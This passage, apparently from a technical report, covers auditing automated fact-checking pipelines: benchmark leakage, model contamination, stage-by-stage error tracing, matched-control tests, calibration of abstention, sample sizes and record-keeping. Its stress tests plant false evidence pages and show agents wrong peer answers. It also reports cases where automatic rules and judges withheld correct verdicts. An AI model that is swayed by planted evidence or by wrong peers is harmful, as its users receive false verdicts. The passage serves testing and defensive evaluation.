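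AVeriTeC requires evidence from before the claim, but this rule is hard to enforce. Lu and Setiawan recovered reliable dates for 2,232 pieces of its evidence and found that 18.8% were later than the claim, though they didn't check a sample of the recovered dates by hand. They then had a model judge claims as true or false. It was 78.2% accurate with only the evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% accurate with all the evidence. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight. Much of the rest probably arose because the date limit also removed undated pages, which left many claims with no evidence.

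A published fact-check is an even more direct leak, since it contains the verdict. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduced QuanTemp++, which excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites and limits searches to pages published before the claim. Only 4.1% of its evidence was published after the claim, and Lu and Setiawan found that such later evidence gave almost no gain on this benchmark.

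These controls still have gaps. Search engines' date filters sometimes return later pages, and a page can keep its old date after an update. JoBlo's story about the Connery letter, for instance, now has a correction at the top. A date limit alone lets through old fact-checks of a hoax that has come back. Excluding fact-checking sites closes that gap but makes the test less realistic, because fact-checkers often rely on earlier checks.

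The document collections that the AVeriTeC organisers build for each claim leak some of the annotators' work. The organisers search with the annotators' questions and answers, then add the pages that the annotators used. Searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims, while the organisers' full set of searches found it for 19. A pipeline that does well with this collection could do much worse on the open web.

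Leakage through training data is the hardest kind to control. The usual remedy is to test on claims made after the model's training cutoff, but newer models soon have later cutoffs. The 2025 AVeriTeC claims date from 2024, while Qwen3, the most-used model in that competition, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025. In AVerImaTeC, only 22 test claims appeared after January 2025, the cutoff of the winner's model. HUMANE scored higher on those 22 than on the rest. The organisers attribute this to evidence being easier to find for recent events, but 22 claims are too few to settle much.

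A claim newer than the model may still be checkable from information in the model's training data. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, asked six models to write fact-checks from memory and compared the evidence in them with the evidence in journalists' articles. Of 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025, between 17% and 29% matched closely enough to count as potentially contaminated, often because older public knowledge was enough to check them. Contamination raised macro-F1 by up to 11.34 points and changed the ranking of the systems. On claims that showed no sign of contamination in any model, every model scored below 56%.

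Calling all of these claims contaminated is strict, because people recycle old hoaxes and a checker should recognise them. The automatic matching also disagreed with human annotators on roughly a fifth of the claims, and two of the models have no published cutoff date. But the results show that a recent date alone doesn't prove that a claim tests a system's ability to search.

A claim-only baseline measures the leak more directly. Researchers run a checker with the claim and no evidence, then subtract:

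gain from evidence = score with evidence − score with the claim only

*ClaimCheck* reports scores of 72.4 for InFact and 53.2 for GPT-4o working from memory, a difference of 19.2 points. A language model that does well without evidence may be using its general knowledge, a memory of the particular claim, or patterns in the wording like those the word-counting classifiers used on ClimateCheck.

Lu and Setiawan tested how much a model relies on memory by hiding the names in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims. Without evidence, a Qwen3 model was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for always answering "refuted". Hiding the names cut the share of true claims it recognised from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points because it also rejected more of the false claims, so the small drop doesn't show that memory is unimportant.

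One true claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine against Covid-19. The model rated it as certainly true, but its rating flipped to certainly false when placeholders replaced the country and the disease. Nobody could tell whether the altered sentence was true, so the flip alone doesn't prove that the model had memorised the answer. An older model, whose training ended before the events, changed its rating in the opposite direction, which makes memorisation a more likely explanation.

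### Copies and independent sources

None of these controls tests whether a system's sources are independent. Suppose the reference evidence for a true claim consists of two facts, that a minister resigned and that she did so on a Tuesday. One system submits an agency report and four reprints of it, and writes that five outlets confirmed the news. Another submits the agency report and the minister's letter. Both cover the two facts, so both have a recall of 1 and get the same credit for their verdicts.

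When Akhtar and colleagues duplicated sentences in the evidence, recall changed by only 0.1%. This improves on the old score, which duplicates could raise, but the new score still doesn't penalize a system for treating copies as separate confirmations.

A claim's origin can affect the score if the annotators recorded it. Fact-checkers traced 5.6% of the claims in the 2025 test set to a satirical source, and a system that misses the satire could lose credit on those. But a reference fact about a claim's origin describes only one source, and a system could cover it without working out which of its other pages copied that source.

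The evidence collections don't test how a checker handles groups of pages that repeat one weak source either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) criticises FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC for testing checkers only with clean and complete evidence. The AVeriTeC competition does add distracting pages, such as reports of a similar event in another city, but its organisers don't describe adding groups that repeat a weak source. To measure how a checker handles such groups, a benchmark has to keep the facts the same and change only where the pages got them, as LaunderBench does with its links.

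## Testing a whole pipeline for these failures

To test how a checker handles copies, weak sources or a misleading agent, an operator has to vary one of them and keep everything else the same. A good first step in an audit is to use the same method to find which stage of the pipeline causes its errors.

### Finding the stage at fault

The operator needs a set of claims for which people have worked out good sub-claims, the pages that settle them and the right verdict. The audit then has four steps:

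1. Run the pipeline twice without changing anything.
2. Replace one stage's output with a correct one, let the later stages run as usual, and count the right verdicts.
3. Do the same for each of the other stages before the verdict.
4. Replace all of these outputs together. Any errors that remain come from the judging stage or from something after it.

Here are invented results for 200 claims:

| What the operator replaced | Right verdicts | Change |
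|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | – |
| Nothing, second run | 123 | +3 |
| Sub-claims | 125 | +5 |
| Evidence | 150 | +30 |
| Summary of the pages the search found | 132 | +12 |
| All three | 160 | +40 |

Better evidence helps most. Better sub-claims help little more than running the pipeline a second time, so improving the splitting agent isn't yet worth the money. The separate gains add up to 47, more than the 40 from replacing everything, because some claims can be corrected by any one of several repairs and are counted more than once. The other 40 errors would remain even with perfect searching and summarising.

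Usmanova and colleagues ran this kind of test by giving models gold evidence. The correct output should have the same form as the output it replaces, because an annotator's tidy answers are easier to use than web pages.

The second unchanged run matters because a model can answer the same request differently. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, sent a judging model identical requests about 293 claims on two occasions, and 20 verdicts changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this in their score. They return a failed agent to one step of its work, correct that step and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original, uncorrected step:

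effect of the correction = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original step

If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the correction and one time out of five without it, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, not 80.

Pavlíček and colleagues also traced the evidence through their own pipeline, which ran on a small Qwen model. They first gave it tiny collections built from the annotators' evidence, so the search could hardly fail. The judge received all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the pipeline still got 62 wrong. In 56 of those cases, the judge had everything it needed.

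For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge read the right sentence and reasoned that the sentence refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic rule changed this to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. Such rules caused 18 of the 33 cases in which the pipeline abstained on a decidable claim despite complete evidence. One rule, which required extra proof for reported speech, blocked a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

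The judge itself abstained in the other 15 cases. In four of them, according to an AI-assisted reading of its replies, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge replied that this didn't address the event. A judge like that would abstain on the Connery letter even after the search agent had found Scoopertino. An operator who saw only the final scores might have paid for a better search engine, which wouldn't have fixed the judge's abstentions.

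A step that looks suspicious in a log may have had no effect on the result, as *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, so reading the logs is no substitute for replacing outputs. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) put a false fact into a known step of an agent's research and let the agent continue. When the fault was in the second step, a language model given the record and the correct answer identified the faulty step in 49% of 51 failed runs. Repairing one step at a time identified it in 59%, which was not a significant improvement.

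### A benchmark that scores each stage

FactArena, a benchmark Lin and colleagues published in January 2026, compares models at each stage instead of replacing their outputs. It starts from 400 claims, half from HOVER and half from FEVEROUS. Each of 16 models splits a claim, extracts evidence from one Google result, and writes a verdict with a justification.

Four judging models (DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B) then compare the outputs in pairs, though none may judge its own. They compare sub-claims with a list merged from all the models' attempts, and evidence with Wikipedia. They rate justifications for helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability. About 13,000 comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players:

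chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The table gives the ratings, with soundness representing the justifications. Each model's ratings on the other three criteria were within 40 points of its soundness rating.

| Model | Splitting | Evidence | Justification | Overall | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1293 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1132 | 1128 | 55.1% |
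| o4-mini | 1081 | 1130 | 1097 | 1108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1082 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1051 | 1042 | 1053 | 1047 | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1018 | 1033 | 1044 | 1042 | 64.3% |
| Grok-3 | 996 | 1008 | 1026 | 1022 | 55.1% |
| Grok-3 mini | 980 | 960 | 959 | 961 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 969 | 955 | 957 | 956 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 973 | 949 | 958 | 949 | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 969 | 924 | 939 | 934 | 55.8% |
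| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 916 | 920 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 919 | 905 | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 936 | 892 | 892 | 891 | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 938 | 889 | 892 | 891 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 899 | 845 | 841 | 842 | 51.8% |

OpenAI's o3 came first at every stage, and its overall rating implies it would win about 75% of comparisons with DeepSeek-R1, which came second. A model's rank by rating often differs from its rank by accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts but came fourth overall, and Llama 4 Maverick was fifth in accuracy but twelfth overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture. But DeepSeek-R1 got only 55.1% of two-way verdicts right, so a high rating may also mean that a model argues well for wrong verdicts.

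The judges' preferences are only a rough guide to people's. Their joint vote matched human choices in 75% of 100 comparisons, while each judge matched the panel's majority about 92.5% of the time. Some of the agreement between judges is automatic, since each judge's own vote counts towards the majority.

All 16 tested models judged 85 of the claims correctly. FactArena had o4-mini, one of the 16, rewrite these claims to mean the opposite, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Further rewriting lowered accuracy again, but some of the new labels look wrong. For example, one rewritten claim is that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won a world's-best award in 1992 and 1993, and that people still debate whether those years were the peak of his career. FactArena labels it "refuted", although the part about the award is true.

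FactArena can help an operator choose a model, and testing each one costs about $15 and takes about three hours. But it can't show which stage caused a wrong verdict, because each model extracts evidence using its own sub-claims and judges using its own evidence. A model may get a poor rating for evidence because it split the claim badly.

### A test for each failure

Once the operator knows which stage to look at, the more specific tests in the table can show what goes wrong there.

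| Failure | What the operator changes | What stays the same | What counts as failure | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting copies | Adds reprints and rewordings of one report | The claim, the first report and the length of the input | The checker accepts more claims, as if it had new sources | Independent reports, which should make it accept more |
| Ignoring origins | Redirects citation links so that two origins become one | The text of every page | The checker still describes the claim as independently confirmed | The version with two origins, which it should accept |
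| Losing a warning at a handoff | Makes the original source openly unreliable | The agents, their instructions and the type of claim | The first agent spots the weakness, but the final answer calls the claim established | A well-sourced claim, which should still come out as established |
| Overstating a source | Makes the claim slightly stronger | The cited passage | The judge scores the stronger claim at least as high | The original claim, which it should accept |
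| Following a wrong peer | Shows the agent a wrong answer from another agent | The question, the evidence and the form of the message | The agent abandons a right answer | A right answer shown to an agent that was wrong |
| Believing planted evidence | Adds a false page to a closed test collection | The claim, the genuine pages and the search limits | A right verdict becomes wrong | A true page in the same position, correcting an outdated one |

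As in LaunderBench, the matched controls are there to catch a system that rejects everything. Jiao and colleagues combine test and control in one score:

discrimination = share of well-sourced claims accepted − share of weakly sourced claims accepted

A checker that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. On the 96 matched cases, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.79 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.03.

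The operator should compare results for the same claims before and after each change, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the totals. When Metales and colleagues replaced one report with three copies, phi4 newly accepted 55 of 80 lies and newly rejected none. Gemini 2.5 Pro newly accepted 22 but newly rejected 12, so the copies had no clear effect on it. To keep the input length constant, the operator can pad the shorter version with reports about unrelated claims, as Metales and colleagues did in one test.

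A test with a wrong peer also needs a control with a right peer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models against both wrong and right groups. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published remedy, which asks a model to reflect, made models keep right answers 7.9 points more often but accept right corrections 15.3 points less often. Testing with wrong peers alone would have made the remedy look like a clear success.

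The other control is to ask the agent to reconsider without showing it any answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of five GPT-4o agents, using questions where the agents had disagreed. About 37% of the answers changed with no outside influence. Among the agents that kept their answer in this control, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw one. An operator who skipped the control would blame the peers for many changes that would have happened anyway.

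Pothuru and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when an agent encounters planted evidence. The agent may resist the false fact and answer correctly, repeat the false fact, or give some other wrong answer. Software can tell these apart by comparing the answer with the original fact and its replacement. The third outcome matters because a false page can ruin a check even when the agent doesn't repeat the page's claim. The test should use a closed collection of pages, because other sites may copy a false page from the open web, as they did with Lily Ray's fake Google update.

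### Abstention and calibration

A pipeline that can abstain needs two scores:

coverage = claims answered / all claims

error rate among answered claims = wrong answers / claims answered

Suppose checker A answers all 100 claims and gets 12 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 12%. Checker B gives the same answers but abstains on 20 claims, including 8 of the 12 that A got wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 4/80, or 5%. B avoids 8 errors but also withholds 12 right answers, which people now have to work out themselves. Abstaining on 20 claims at random would have avoided only two or three errors, so B is good at choosing when to abstain.

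Many systems abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. This works best if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group verdicts by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 50 verdicts have 90% confidence but only 40 are right, the gap is 10 points. If another 50 have 70% confidence and 35 are right, the gap is zero, and the average is 5 points. Good calibration isn't enough, because a checker that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to withhold.

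*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, July 2026) tested an agent that may answer "uncertain". The agent runs on GPT-5.4, searches the web and academic papers, and can run code. It answered 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage) and got two of those wrong, an error rate of 2.2%. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and also got two wrong, an error rate of 2.1%, so the agent's six abstentions didn't reduce the number of errors.

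The claims were probably too easy to show the value of abstaining, since GPT-5.4 got 92 of the 95 right with no tools. Yang describes abstention as a safety measure and notes that five of the six abstentions were on claims whose evidence came from ordinary web pages. But most of the claims were in that category, and the agent assigned the categories itself. The agent was less well calibrated than the search system, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 5.1 points compared with 1.0. But this calculation counts every "uncertain" answer as wrong, which makes an abstaining system look worse.

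An operator can choose the threshold using a separate set of claims. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this with claims about left and right. For each possible threshold, the procedure calculates an upper limit on the error rate among answered claims. Among the thresholds with an acceptable limit, it picks the one that lets the system answer the most claims. If none is acceptable, the system abstains on every claim. Trying more thresholds increases the chance that one looks good by luck, so the final choice needs a test on fresh claims.

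The operator should repeat that test whenever the instructions change. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies citations, a change in wording raised Claude Sonnet's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

The test collection also affects how well a system seems to abstain. Using small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline correctly abstained on 49 of 65 Wikipedia claims that lacked enough evidence. With all of Wikipedia to search, it abstained on only 14. For 39 of the claims, the small collections held nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full collection held related pages, and the judge usually treated them as supporting or refuting the claim. A useful test of abstention therefore includes pages that discuss the subject without settling the claim.

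### How many tests are enough

A clean result on a small test can hide a serious failure rate. If a pipeline fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

A pipeline with a true failure rate of 3% still passes 100 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 0.048), so 100 clean tests put the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean tests (0.99^300 = 0.049). The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. If one test fails, the operator needs about 475 tests in total to keep the limit at 1%, and if two fail, about 630.

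The three models that accepted none of LaunderBench's 100 weak claims could therefore still fail on up to about 3% of such cases. By the same standard, the two errors in Yang's 89 answers could reflect a true error rate of almost 7%. Even at a 1% error rate, a newsroom that checks 1,000 similar claims a month would publish about ten bad verdicts a month.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Thirty stories in ten wordings each are closer to 30 tests than to 300, and running one case five times mostly measures how much the model's output varies. The controls need a large sample too. A pipeline that rejects 300 weak claims and accepts 20 good ones might still reject one good claim in eight. The limits also apply only to cases like those in the test, and an attacker will look for cases that differ from them.

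### Records that make an audit possible

An operator can run these tests on past checks only if the pipeline has kept the right records:

- **Queries:** the wording and time of each search, the results it returned, and the pages that the agent skipped or couldn't open.
- **Pages as read:** the exact text the agent received. The page may change later, as JoBlo's Connery story did.
- **Origins:** the source that each page gives for the claim, the evidence that one page copied another, and a note where the origin is unknown.
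- **Handoffs:** everything each agent received and everything it passed on, including any warnings.
- **Votes:** each agent's verdict before and after it saw the others', and the final verdict before and after any automatic rule.
- **Setup:** the model versions, instructions and settings.

Pavlíček and colleagues could tell which abstentions came from the judge and which came from the rules only because they had saved both verdicts. An agent's account of its reasons can't replace these records, as Naphade's test with Llama showed.

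Saved pages also let researchers repeat a check under the same conditions, which a live search can't guarantee. Before Canale and Soulis change a step, their software repeats all the earlier steps and confirms that every result is identical. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) focuses on which reconstructed runs are close enough to the original to use in later analysis.

### Human review, live trials and corrections

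Laboratory tests measure failures that someone has already thought of. A person who checks a sample of finished verdicts can find new ones, such as a misleading photo caption or a joke that the pipeline took literally. The sample should include abstentions as well as every kind of vote. Reviewers should research the claim before they see the pipeline's answer, so its explanation doesn't steer them towards the same sources.

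A live trial on a month of real claims can estimate how often the failures happen in practice. This includes how common citation laundering is on the web, which LaunderBench can't measure because its cases are invented. The pipeline can run alongside the newsroom's usual work without publishing anything, much as in RealTiCheck's live test. This tests it on blocked pages, missing evidence and stories that change by the hour. The trial can also measure how long people spend on the claims the pipeline leaves undecided, which coverage alone doesn't show.

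A model that supervises the pipeline also needs to be tested while the pipeline is running. Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five at stepping in while the agent was still working, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Their agents did office work for a fictional online shop, so the gap may be a different size in fact-checking.

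Corrections reveal errors that got past all of these checks, though only those that somebody noticed. For each one, the newsroom can record how long the wrong verdict stayed up, which stage caused it and who found it. It can then turn the case into a new test, with a matched control. The records also let the newsroom find every other verdict that relied on the same page, which is especially important if the pipeline reuses evidence from earlier checks.
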